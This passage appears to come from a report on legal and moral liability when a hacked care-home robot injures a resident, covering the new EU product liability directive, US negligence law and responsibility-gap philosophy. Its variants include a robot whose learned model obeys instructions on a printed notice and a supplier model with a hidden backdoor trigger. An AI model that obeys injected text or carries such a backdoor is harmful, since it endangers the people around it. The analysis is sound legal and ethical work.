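The resident whose hip the robot broke has a claim against the attacker, but an attacker may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. The claims that matter in practice are against the manufacturer, the supplier of the learned model and the care home.

Such claims usually rest on negligence or strict liability. In negligence, the resident has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant has to pay even if it took all reasonable care, though strict product liability still requires the resident to show that the robot was defective. In either case, the carelessness or defect must have caused the injury, and the defendant can argue that the criminal caused it instead.

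### Which European rules apply

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability directive. It covers products that reach the EU market, or that a business first uses there, after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the old directive, even if they injure somebody in 2030. Each robot's own date determines which directive applies, so two identical robots in one care home can fall under different rules.

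A later substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules, according to the law firm Jones Day's briefing *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). An ordinary security patch probably would not, because under the explanatory recitals of the adopted text, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), an updated product counts as new only if the update is a substantial modification.

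A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late in passing them. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), another law firm's survey, found in the summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress.

Germany has since passed its new product liability law. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced the parliamentary vote for 8 October, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the law applies from 9 December. As of 4 December, the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Northern Ireland has the same deadline as the EU countries, according to *Transposition Time Updates* (CMS, 2026).

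If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, its residents cannot normally enforce the directive against a private manufacturer. They can ask a court to read existing national law, as far as its wording allows, in line with the directive, and may have a claim against the state for the delay.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove negligence in cases involving AI, against operators as well as manufacturers. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so whether the care home was negligent depends on national law.

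### What counts as a defect

Under Article 7 of the European Union directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is what the public at large is entitled to expect, rather than what a particular resident believed. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, its foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. A robot for frail residents must therefore meet a higher standard than one for a warehouse.

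Software counts as a product whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A connected service counts as a component if the robot needs it for one of its functions. The cloud service that let one Shark vacuum send commands to others would probably count as a component. An internet provider is not liable for a lost connection, but a robot that becomes dangerous when the connection drops may be defective.

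Article 7 also lists "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements" among the things a court must consider. Under recital 32, a vulnerability can make a product defective, for example if the product fails to meet those requirements. Not every vulnerability does, because the public is not entitled to expect flawless software. A court would probably find a robot defective if its maker had built the same key into every unit. The flaws that Laflamme needed about three months to find in the G1 would be harder to judge.

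The test also covers a product's ability to keep learning after the sale. A manufacturer that designs a robot capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour hurts someone. It could not avoid liability by showing that the robot had learned a dangerous movement in the care home.

In variant C, the learned model followed instructions on a printed notice. The resident could argue that people are entitled to expect a care robot not to do that. A warning in the manual to keep printed instructions out of the robot's sight would not be enough, because under the recitals a warning alone cannot make a defective product safe. The manufacturer might reply that no current model can reliably separate instructions from other text. That reply would be weak if the manufacturer could have limited what an unverified instruction can make the robot do.

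### Flaws that emerge after the sale

A manufacturer normally has a defence if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. This defence is more attractive to robot manufacturers because encryption that is secure in 2027 may be breakable five years later. Article 11 removes the defence when the defect comes from software, a connected service or a lack of updates needed for safety, if these are within the manufacturer's control, which includes being able to supply updates.

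The manufacturer in variant B therefore could not use the flaw's late emergence as a defence. The directive does not require manufacturers to issue patches, but they may have to pay compensation if a missing patch leaves the robot defective and someone is hurt. Prighter's *Recital 31*, which reproduces part of the Cyber Resilience Act, describes the two laws as complementary. The act requires patches, and the directive provides compensation when their absence causes harm.

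A manufacturer may keep control of a product even after announcing the end of support, because the definition of control refers to the ability to supply updates, not a promise to do so. No court has ruled on this yet. The right to compensation generally expires ten years after the product reaches the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

In variant A, the care home failed to install a patch. Under Recital 51, a manufacturer is not liable for a missing update if it supplied the update and the owner did not install it. But if the vulnerability was in the software from the start, as the keys in Unitree's robots were, the robot may have been defective when it was sold. The manufacturer would then have to argue that a robot with a patch available is as safe as people are entitled to expect. That argument would be more convincing if the patch installed automatically overnight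 than if staff had to find it on a website.

The manufacturer in variant D would probably use the development risk defence. This protects a manufacturer that can prove the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what this manufacturer knew.

The manufacturer would argue that nobody could have found the backdoor without knowing its trigger. The resident could answer that researchers had published work on both the danger and how to detect it. But detectors such as TMT respond when a trigger appears, so they might have raised an alarm when the robot picked up the tray but not revealed the backdoor beforehand. The result may also depend on the country, since Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence while Germany keeps it for most products.

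### When a criminal is one of the causes

Under Article 13 of the European Union directive, liability is not reduced when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The 1985 directive had a similar rule, but recital 55 of the new directive gives the exploitation of a cybersecurity vulnerability as an example. A manufacturer therefore cannot limit compensation to a quarter of the damage by arguing that the hacker was three-quarters to blame.

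The resident still has to prove that the defect was one of the causes of the injury. If the robot had a serious Bluetooth flaw but the attacker used a password that a carer had given away, the flaw would not have caused the injury. Investigators therefore need to find out how the attacker got in, but an attacker with root access may have erased the evidence.

Article 13 covers omissions as well as acts. If the manufacturer is liable in variant A, the care home's failure to install the patch does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the resident. Compensation can be reduced only if the injured person, or someone they are responsible for, was at fault, and a resident is not responsible for the care home's computers. But someone who ignored update notices on their own robot at home could lose part or all of their compensation.

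### Whom the resident can sue, and for what

The directive lets the resident claim compensation from the robot's manufacturer and the manufacturer of a defective component. In variant D, they could sue both the supplier of the poisoned model and the firm that built it into the robot. Each can be liable for the full amount, though the resident cannot collect it twice. If the robot's manufacturer is outside the EU, the resident can also claim from its importer or authorised representative in the EU. This matters for a Unitree robot, because suing in Europe is much easier than enforcing a judgment in China.

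Volunteers who write open-source software are exempt from liability if they supply it outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds their software, such as a ROS 2 package, into its robot remains liable for defects in the software.

The care home is not normally liable under the directive because it only uses the robot. It could count as a manufacturer, as under the safety rules, if it substantially modified the robot without the original manufacturer's consent, for example to close a security hole. Otherwise, the resident would have to sue the care home under national law for carelessness or breach of contract.

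The directive covers injuries such as a broken hip and medically recognised psychological harm, and national law determines what the resident receives for pain and suffering. It does not cover an invasion of privacy on its own, so most known attacks on household robots, including the spying and abuse through Ecovacs vacuums, would fall outside it, although data protection law may help those victims.

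### Who has to prove what

The resident must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Without help, this would be nearly impossible in variant D, because the evidence is in the manufacturer's files and in a model with millions of parameters.

Under Article 9 of the European Union directive, the resident must first present enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, including software records, test results and vulnerability reports. It may require the manufacturer to compile this material in an understandable form, while protecting trade secrets. Reed Smith warns that many EU countries do not protect a company's messages to and from its in-house lawyers. In variant B, this could expose an internal discussion about whether to delay the patch.

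Article 10 then allows the court to presume some facts unless the manufacturer disproves them:

| What the resident shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose evidence as ordered | The robot was defective |
| The robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | The robot was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use | The robot was defective |
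| The robot was defective and the injury is typical of that defect | The defect caused the injury |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

A robot arm that suddenly strikes a resident looks like an obvious malfunction. The manufacturer might argue that the robot worked correctly and only carried out the attacker's commands. This argument could hurt its case, because accepting commands from a stranger may itself be the defect.

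The last row of the table is the most useful in cases involving attacks on learned models. The recitals mention machine learning as a reason why proof may be too difficult, and a claimant can show this difficulty without explaining how the AI system works. But the resident still needs evidence that a defect was likely. An unexplained swing of the arm could also have come from a carer's instruction or from an intruder who had stolen a valid password. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden plan less demanding wording for "excessive difficulties", which courts may eventually find incompatible with the directive.

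Logs could settle many of these questions. A log on a separate server might show which software version the robot was running, who connected to it and which command moved the arm. If the law required such a log and the manufacturer built the robot without one, the court should presume a defect. That presumption would not apply if the robot kept the required log and the attacker erased it. Some records may be on the care home's network, and if the care home is not a party to the lawsuit, the directive leaves national law to decide when it must hand them over.

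Manufacturers now create another record when they report attacks. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) explains that they must follow the early warning with a full notification within 72 hours of discovery. A final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. If a court ordered disclosure of the reports, their dates could help a resident prove when the manufacturer knew about an attack. A negligence claim may depend on that proof, although strict liability does not require it.

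### Negligence and defect in the United States

State law governs most injury claims in the United States, so liability for harm done by a hacked robot varies by state. An injured resident could usually sue the manufacturer for negligence and for selling a defective product.

Judges sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution for which:

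B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose a patch costs $200,000 to develop for 10,000 robots, or $20 each, and an injury costs $300,000. Not patching is careless if the flaw has more than a 1 in 15,000 chance of injuring someone over a robot's life. A jury would have to estimate P from published flaws and known attacks.

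In design defect cases, courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. In variant C, the resident might propose a design that accepts movement commands only from verified users, and the manufacturer could reply that this would make the robot much less useful in a care home. Some states also allow a claim if the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect.

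American law is stricter about manufacturing defects, where a product departs from its intended design. The manufacturer is liable for these even if it took every possible care. A hidden trigger is not part of the intended design, so the resident in variant D could argue that the poisoned model is a manufacturing defect. The manufacturer might answer that every robot had the same model, which makes the problem look more like a design defect. The law has not settled how to classify such defects in learned models.

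A manufacturer's duties after the sale are generally weaker than under the new European directive. Many states require a manufacturer to warn users about a serious danger it discovers later, but generally do not require a recall or repair unless a statute or regulator does. In variant B, the resident would therefore do better to rely on the original flaw and the lack of a warning than on the missing patch. Proof that the manufacturer knew about the flaw would strengthen a negligence claim and might lead to punitive damages.

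### Criminals in American injury cases

In the United States, a careless defendant can be liable even when a criminal directly caused the harm. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord liable after an intruder attacked a tenant in a shared hallway. Earlier crimes in the building had made another one foreseeable, and the landlord had let security decline. A robot manufacturer that ignored published attacks would be in a similar position.

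Winkelman, Buenaventura and colleagues (2019) applied this kind of reasoning to self-driving cars in *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles*, written for the American research organisation RAND. They concluded that existing law was flexible enough for most claims, and that makers of vehicles, parts and software might be liable for criminal hacks. They expected product liability to matter most, along with warranty and privacy law. They also advised manufacturers and operators to follow reports of attacks and take precautions. Each public advisory makes it harder for a company to argue that it could not have foreseen an attack.

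The best-known lawsuits over hackable cars did not test this prediction, because nobody had been physically injured. In *Cahen v. Toyota*, owners sued Toyota, Ford and General Motors, alleging that their cars' computer systems were vulnerable to hacking. A federal court dismissed the case in 2015, and an appeals court agreed in 2017 that the risk of a future hack was too speculative.

*Flynn v. FCA* followed a 2015 demonstration in which researchers took remote control of a Jeep on a highway. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Owners argued that they had paid too much for cars with poor security, but in 2022 an appeals court found that they had not supported this with evidence. These cases concerned who has the right to sue in federal court, and the resident with the broken hip would clearly have it. They would matter more to a care home that wanted a court to order a repair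 before anyone was hurt.

Thieves stole many Kia and Hyundai cars that lacked a common anti-theft device after videos showing the method spread online. In November 2023, a federal judge in California let cities pursue claims against both companies, despite the companies' argument that criminals had caused the losses. The ruling was preliminary and did not concern a network attack, but it shows that a court may treat crime as a foreseeable result of weak product security.

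Even if the resident wins, they may not recover their full damages, because some states divide liability between the defendant and the criminal. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter*, a 1991 California case about an assault outside a bar, the jury put 75 per cent of the fault on the attacker, 20 per cent on the bar and 5 per cent on the victim. California limits each defendant's liability for pain and suffering to its own share of the fault.

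A California jury might award the resident $300,000 for medical costs and $400,000 for pain, and assign 75 per cent of the blame to the hacker and 25 per cent to a careless manufacturer. The manufacturer could then have to pay all the medical costs but only $100,000 for pain. If nobody found the hacker, the resident would lose the other $300,000 awarded for pain. Florida's supreme court, by contrast, decided in 1997 that a careless business could not reduce its share by blaming an intentional attacker. Under Article 13 of the European directive, a liable manufacturer could not reduce its share that way either.

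### Insurer-first compensation in Britain

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to compensate victims if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. Victims do not have to prove a defect or carelessness. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer.

The act makes an exception for missing software updates. A policy may exclude cover for an insured person's own injuries if they failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The insurer still has to pay an injured pedestrian, but the policy may let it recover the money from the person who failed to install the update. This rule would work well in variant A, because the resident would receive compensation and the care home would bear the cost of ignoring the patch.

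Under the act, a car is driving itself only when no individual is controlling it, which leaves some doubt about hacked cars. A car would probably still qualify if an attacker had altered its software in advance, but if the attacker steered it from a laptop, the insurer might argue that an individual was in control.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a system for authorising self-driving cars. A company must take responsibility for how an authorised car drives, while the person in the driving seat is largely immune from prosecution for its driving. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the system fully into force in the second half of 2027.

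Neither act covers a robot inside a care home. In Great Britain, the resident would rely on negligence or on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the old European directive. The 1987 act covers goods, including a robot with software inside it, but it is uncertain whether it covers software supplied separately. In 2025 the Law Commission of England and Wales began reviewing product liability, including how it should apply to digital products and AI. Until the law changes, a resident in Northern Ireland may have clearer rights over a missing update than one in Great Britain.

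### The four variants under European and American law

The table applies where the robot reached the EU market after 8 December 2026 and the country concerned has implemented the directive. "Settled" means the text or well-established case law gives the answer. "Inference" means no court has yet decided the point for a hacked robot.

| Variant | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A: the care home did not install a patch | **Settled:** the care home's omission does not reduce what a liable manufacturer owes the resident. **Inference:** the manufacturer is liable if the flaw was there at the sale and the patch was hard to install. | **Settled:** the resident can sue the care home for carelessness. **Inference:** a jury would put much of the blame on the care home if the patch was easy to install. |
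| B: the manufacturer knew but issued no patch | **Settled:** the manufacturer cannot escape by showing that the flaw arose after the sale, if it could supply updates. **Inference:** a court would find the robot defective. | **Settled:** knowledge of the flaw is evidence of carelessness. **Inference:** the manufacturer is liable for the original flaw or for failing to warn. |
| C: the robot obeyed a printed notice | **Settled:** a third party's act does not reduce liability for a defect. **Inference:** obeying the notice was a defect. | **Settled:** a criminal act does not automatically end liability if it was foreseeable. **Inference:** published attacks with signs made this one foreseeable. |
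| D: the supplier's model had a backdoor | **Settled:** the resident can sue both the manufacturer and the supplier of a defective model. **Inference:** the development risk defence may fail where the country allows it. | **Settled:** a manufacturer can be liable for a defective component. **Inference:** the backdoor counts as a manufacturing defect. |

The resident has the strongest case in variant B, where both legal systems allow a plausible claim against a manufacturer that could have prevented the injury. The case is least certain in variant D. The robot's behaviour there is obviously unacceptable, but neither system has settled how to treat a defect that ordinary tests could not reveal.

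### Whether insurance covers the attack

A victim who wins in court may still go uncompensated if the liable company cannot pay. The European directive does not require manufacturers to buy insurance, although the Commission must report by December 2030 on whether suitable policies are available. Care homes often have liability insurance, but a policy written to cover accidents such as falls and kitchen fires may exclude cyberattacks.

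One widely used clause, written for marine insurance in 2003 and known as CL380, excludes losses from the use of a computer as a means of inflicting harm. Under that wording, an insurer might pay if the robot struck a resident because of a software mistake but refuse if a hacker caused the same movement. A care home that also has specialist cyber insurance might still not be covered for the resident's broken hip, because many cyber policies cover lost data, investigations and ransom demands but exclude bodily injury.

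An insurer might not pay for harm done by a hacked robot if a state backed the attack. After the NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers, which argued that a war exclusion applied. A New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023, but by then Lloyd's of London had told its insurers to exclude certain state-backed attacks from specialist cyber policies.

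Anderson, Kalra and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Insurance and Liability in the Transformative Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, expected liability for self-driving cars in the United States to shift from drivers towards manufacturers. If the same happens with care robots, insurers will cover fewer separate operators and more manufacturers whose products share the same flaws. A single attack could then be much more expensive.

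Suppose 10,000 robots each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone in a year, and each injury costs €100,000. The expected cost is €1 million a year, or €100 per robot. If the injuries are independent, about ten will happen in a typical year, and more than 20 will happen only about once in 600 years. An insurer with €2 million available could pay all the claims in nearly every year.

If the only danger is instead a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack in which every robot injures someone, the expected cost is still €100 per robot, but the total cost in a year with an attack is €1 billion. An insurer collecting €1 million a year cannot prepare for that, so it may exclude the risk or charge far more than the expected cost.

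### The argument for strict liability

There are good reasons to make manufacturers pay for defects that attackers exploit, though liability without fault is not the only way to divide the risks of modern production fairly. Britain's insurer-first system and public compensation funds are alternatives, so European Union lawmakers go too far when they call liability without fault the "sole means" in recital 2 of the Product Liability Directive.

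A strictly liable manufacturer has a financial reason to prevent attacks even if a court would struggle to identify a careless decision. Steven Shavell, an economist of law, compared the two approaches in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). The following invented figures, for one robot over its working life, illustrate the basic reasoning:

| Level of security | Cost of security | Expected cost of injuries | Total |
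|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | €0 | €200 | €200 |
| Good | €50 | €60 | €110 |
| Very high | €150 | €30 | €180 |

If the manufacturer pays for all the injuries, it will choose good security because that has the lowest total cost. A negligence rule leads to the same choice if the court correctly requires good security, but the residents bear the remaining €60 because the manufacturer was not careless. The court also needs to know what the precautions would have cost and how much they would have helped, which the manufacturer can estimate better.

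Strict liability also spreads the cost of an injury, because the manufacturer can add €60 to the price of every robot, while a resident with a broken hip would have to bear the whole loss alone. Buyers can't easily compare the security of robots themselves, so a higher price for a dangerous robot may be one of the few signs of risk they receive.

Manufacturers can object that perfect security is impossible. That would be a strong objection to a rule that made them pay for every successful hack, but the European rule requires a defect. The figures above also show why strict liability would not force a manufacturer to spend another €100 to prevent €30 of harm. Manufacturers can also object that they are victims of the attack, but this matters more to moral blame than to compensation. A manufacturer that is a victim may still be better able than the resident to prevent the loss or pay for it.

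A more serious problem is that one attack could injure thousands of people at once. Strict liability cannot compensate them all if the first large attack bankrupts the manufacturer. A small company might even take greater risks, because it cannot lose more than it owns. The directive forbids financial caps on liability, but bankruptcy can limit what victims receive in much the same way.

*Who Pays if Self-Driving Cars Are Hacked?* (Pinnace, 2021) reports that researchers from the universities of Exeter and Sheffield Hallam found existing motor insurance inadequate for mass hacking and proposed that governments insure manufacturers against it. Britain and the United States already support insurance against terrorism.

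Article 8 of the European Union directive allows countries to use compensation schemes when a liable company is insolvent, preferably funded from sources other than public revenue. A levy on robot manufacturers would meet that condition, and the rate could be higher for companies with poor security. Cheap public insurance that charged every company the same rate, regardless of its security, would weaken the incentive strict liability is supposed to create. The most convincing arrangement is therefore strict liability for ordinary losses, with a levy-funded scheme for attacks too large for a manufacturer and its insurers to cover.

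Operators may also become less careful if manufacturers always pay. In variant A, installing the patch might take the care home's staff an hour, but the manufacturer cannot directly make them do it. Even if the manufacturer is strictly liable, the resident can still sue the care home for carelessness, and national law may let the manufacturer recover part of the compensation from the care home.

That recovery may come years later, so it is a weak incentive for a busy manager. Manufacturers could do more through the robot's design, for example by making it keep away from people until staff install an urgent patch. This would also reduce the manufacturer's liability. But it would let the manufacturer take a robot out of use remotely, and a care home that depends on the robot to help residents out of bed would need enough staff to manage without it.

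## Moral responsibility for harm done by an attacked robot

If an attacked robot breaks a resident's hip, a court can order the manufacturer to pay without deciding that anyone at the company behaved badly. The resident's family may still want to know who did wrong, who owes them an explanation, and who should put things right. These are moral questions, and each may have a different answer.

### Kinds of responsibility

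Causal responsibility means contributing to an outcome. The attacker contributed to the resident's fall, but so did the robot's arm and the carer who sent the robot across the room. Blameworthiness means deserving criticism or resentment for what happened. Answerability is the duty to explain one's decisions to the people they affected. The duty to repair requires helping the injured person and correcting what went wrong. A parent whose toddler breaks a neighbour's window may have done nothing wrong but still owes the neighbour an explanation and a new pane.

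Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, make similar distinctions and add active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. People can fail in this duty because they don't realise they have it, as when a care home manager believes that updating the robots is somebody else's job.

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The control condition requires that the person could have affected the outcome by acting differently. The knowledge condition requires that they knew the relevant facts or should have known them. If only actual knowledge counted, a manager could escape blame by never reading security notices.

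### The responsibility-gap argument

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no one seems to meet the conditions for blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, imagined an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that discovers it can save battery power by galloping. It gallops through a flat and injures a small child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop and the parents did not ask for it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

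1. People deserve blame for what a machine does only if they could sufficiently predict and control it.
2. A machine that keeps learning in use changes the rules it acts on, so its makers and users cannot sufficiently predict or control what it does.
3. So nobody deserves blame for the harm that results from what it has learned.
4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do their work.

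He concluded that moral practice and the law would have to find a way of dealing with these harms.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues that armies should not use autonomous weapons. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers are not to blame if they disclosed the system's limits, or if it made a choice they could neither predict nor control. The more the aircraft chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the commanding officer who sent it. Blaming the machine makes no sense unless people could punish it, and punishment requires something that can suffer. Sparrow's objection to these weapons rests on the premise that a war is fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.

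Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that someone can be blamed for an earlier decision. A car company manager who puts a vehicle on public roads, knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour, may deserve blame for a crash that nobody could have predicted in detail. Matthias had already allowed that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without advertising its dangers, but he set this aside as a different point. For a care-home robot, it is probably the main point. Premise 2 is about particular movements, and a manufacturer that cannot predict those can still limit the arm's speed or decide not to sell the robot.

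To prevent responsibility gaps, they also propose that for each important action of the system, at least one person involved in its design or use should understand what the system can and cannot do, and know that others may legitimately hold them responsible for that action. On this view, a gap is often a sign that somebody organised the work badly.

Some harm may remain that nobody could reasonably have prevented. In a 2016 paper that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, Simpson and Müller accept this. They argue that bridges occasionally collapse although nobody was careless, and that society tolerates this if builders have made the risk as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this lets engineers decide how safe is safe enough, which is the question in dispute.

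*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow relies on an incoherent idea, a machine that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. If the machine does not really decide, the decisions belong to people. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers is a partial answer, because children can make real choices before they are mature enough to be fully blamed for them. But nobody has shown that a robot carrying trays makes choices in that sense, so the argument from earlier decisions applies to it more easily than to Sparrow's imagined aircraft.

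Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but suggest that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance, like signing a blank cheque. The head of a robot company could do this by promising to explain every serious injury and make amends for it. The promise would settle who has to answer for an injury, but volunteering does not make a person blameworthy for an injury they could not have prevented.

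### Whether an attacker closes the gap

An attack undermines the third step of the gap argument. In variant A, the attacker controlled the robot, knew what they were doing, and had no right to do it. The attacker therefore deserves blame even if everyone else involved was careful.

The attacker is morally responsible for the harm even if investigators never identify them. An unidentified attacker will not tell the family why the robot was open to attack, so the manufacturer and the care home have a duty to explain this, whether or not they were at fault.

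The attacker may also not have wanted anyone to get hurt. If the person who put up the notice in variant C meant the robot to wave its arms as a joke, they would still deserve blame for recklessness, because sudden movements among frail people are obviously dangerous. In variant D, someone may have poisoned the training data years earlier without knowing who would buy the model. They are less culpable than an attacker who waited until the resident was within reach, but they knew they were making some robot dangerous to somebody.

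An attack may have succeeded only because others were negligent. Blaming the attacker does not settle how much blame those people deserve, because blame, unlike compensation, is not a fixed amount to be divided. For example, two people who rob a bank together are not each half as guilty as a lone robber.

### The unlocked door

The manufacturer might still argue that a criminal's free choice breaks the causal link between its carelessness and the injury. This argument has some merit. If a householder forgets to lock the front door and a thief gets in, most people blame the thief. Otherwise, criminals could make other people guilty simply by exploiting their mistakes. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in 1959 that people ordinarily trace harm back to a deliberate act and no further. They also recognised exceptions, such as when someone had a duty to guard against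 that very act.

The householder risked mainly their own belongings. A closer comparison is a decorator working alone in a client's house who goes out and leaves the door open. The thief is still responsible for the theft, but the client can reasonably blame the decorator too, because the decorator had accepted a duty to protect the client's property. A manufacturer that sells a networked robot to care homes has accepted a similar duty to people who cannot protect themselves from the robot.

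Comparing the manufacturer of an attacked robot to a householder who left a door unlocked understates the manufacturer's responsibility in some ways. A hijacked robot can break bones, and a manufacturer that builds the same key into every robot exposes all of them, whereas the householder exposes one house. In another way the comparison is too harsh, because anyone can check whether a door is locked, but some software flaws escape competent engineers for years. A manufacturer whose robot is breached by a very skilled attacker may be more like a householder whose good lock was picked.

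Suppose that a burst of radio interference, rather than an attacker, had swung the arm through the flaw in variant B, and that the manufacturer had known of this risk for months. Nearly everyone would blame the manufacturer for doing nothing. Its conduct is the same when a person exploits the flaw, so the attacker's guilt alone cannot excuse it. The attacker's act relieves others of responsibility only if they had no good reason to expect it or no reasonable way to guard against it. When they do remain responsible, their carelessness is still normally a lesser wrong than deliberately hijacking the robot.

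### Who deserves blame in variants A to D

The table applies the control and knowledge conditions to everyone except the attacker. "User" means the resident who asked the robot to bring the tray.

| | A: patch not installed | B: no patch issued | C: printed notice | D: poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Little, if the patch was easy to find and install | Serious blame: it knew and could act | Some, if it let unverified text start a risky movement | Depends on how it chose and tested the model |
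| Model supplier | None | None | Some, if it hid the model's weakness | Serious blame if it knew or ignored warnings, little if someone deceived it despite careful checks |
| Care home | Serious blame, if it had received the notice | Little, unless someone had warned it | Little, unless it ignored instructions about notices | None |
| Attending staff | None, unless updates were their job | None | None, unless they recognised the danger and left the notice up | None |
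| User | None | None | None | None |

Saying that "the care home" is responsible in variant A leaves open which person is. The notice may have gone to a manager who had left, while the new manager assumed that the leasing company handled updates and the IT contractor thought its contract covered only office computers. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that organisations produced such gaps in responsibility long before learning machines did. Whether or not the robot can learn, the director who never assigned the job of updating it is the most likely person to blame, because they could have assigned it and should have known that a networked robot needs updates.

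In variant C, the manufacturer might reasonably have failed to think of an attack with signs before researchers had demonstrated such attacks, but it could not claim that now.

Variant D comes closest to a real gap in responsibility. Suppose the supplier screened its data, the manufacturer tested the model thoroughly, and neither could have found the trigger. Then only the attacker deserves blame, and nobody may ever find them. The manufacturer would still owe the resident an account of where the model came from and what tests it had passed. It would also have to withdraw the model from its other robots. Because it would now know about the danger, it would deserve blame if it left the model in use and a second resident was hurt.

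### When nobody can tell an attack from a mistake

Suppose instead that the arm swings, the resident falls, and no one can tell from the records whether an attacker or an ordinary error in the learned model caused it. The manufacturer announces that the robot "was hacked".

A manufacturer that blames an accident on an attack has an excuse only if the attack happened and the manufacturer had taken reasonable precautions against it. Learned models often fail without any interference, while no publicly known attack on a robot in use has injured anyone. If ordinary errors cause nine such accidents for every one that an attacker causes, the manufacturer's claim has a 10 per cent chance of being true before anyone looks at the evidence. The manufacturer would need to support it, for example with records of an unauthorised login.

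The family can often judge the manufacturer without knowing the cause. If a cheap limit on the arm's speed would have prevented the broken hip either way, the manufacturer was equally careless to leave it out. A company that builds a robot without a secure log should not get the benefit of the doubt, because companies could then avoid blame by keeping poor records.

Companies could also misuse the opposite excuse by calling an attack a "rare AI error". This might spare a manufacturer an embarrassing admission about security, but it would leave other care homes unaware that an attacker was active. If the company does not know whether an attack or an error caused the harm, it should say so, publish what evidence it has and guard against both. That may not satisfy the family, but it is a better way to meet the duty to answer than a confident guess.

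### The moral crumple zone

When the cause of harm is obscure, people may blame whoever was nearest. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technical system and its reputation, because blame falls on a human operator who had limited control over the system.

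Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the core. Operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off pumps that would have helped to cool the core. Managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe but kept the reactor running. Within two weeks of the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

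Elish saw a similar danger after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber.

The carer in the care-home case could easily end up in the same position. Relatives may ask why nobody pressed the stop button, although an arm can swing faster than a person can react. The manufacturer may point to a line in the manual requiring staff to supervise the robot at all times. Matthias explains that such a requirement normally has moral weight because the manual describes how the machine will behave, which gives operators control over it. But a hijacked robot no longer behaves as described, so the carer never had the control the manual was supposed to provide.

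Elish's idea does not excuse every operator. The operators at Three Mile Island did make the accident worse, and a carer who ignored a clear alarm because it was nearly lunchtime would deserve some blame. The idea also does not fit the director in variant A, who had the authority to get the patch installed. Whether someone is a scapegoat depends on what they knew and could have done. A care home can help its staff by writing down, before an accident, which alarms they must act on and which decisions belong to managers.

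### How people assign blame

Experiments can test whether people judge this way. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (2023), Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues gave 206 people in Britain illustrated stories about six traffic incidents. Half were told that the driver was an experienced human, and half that it was an autonomous system. Both drivers had impeccable safety records and did the same things. Each incident had three versions: a near miss, a minor accident and an accident with injuries.

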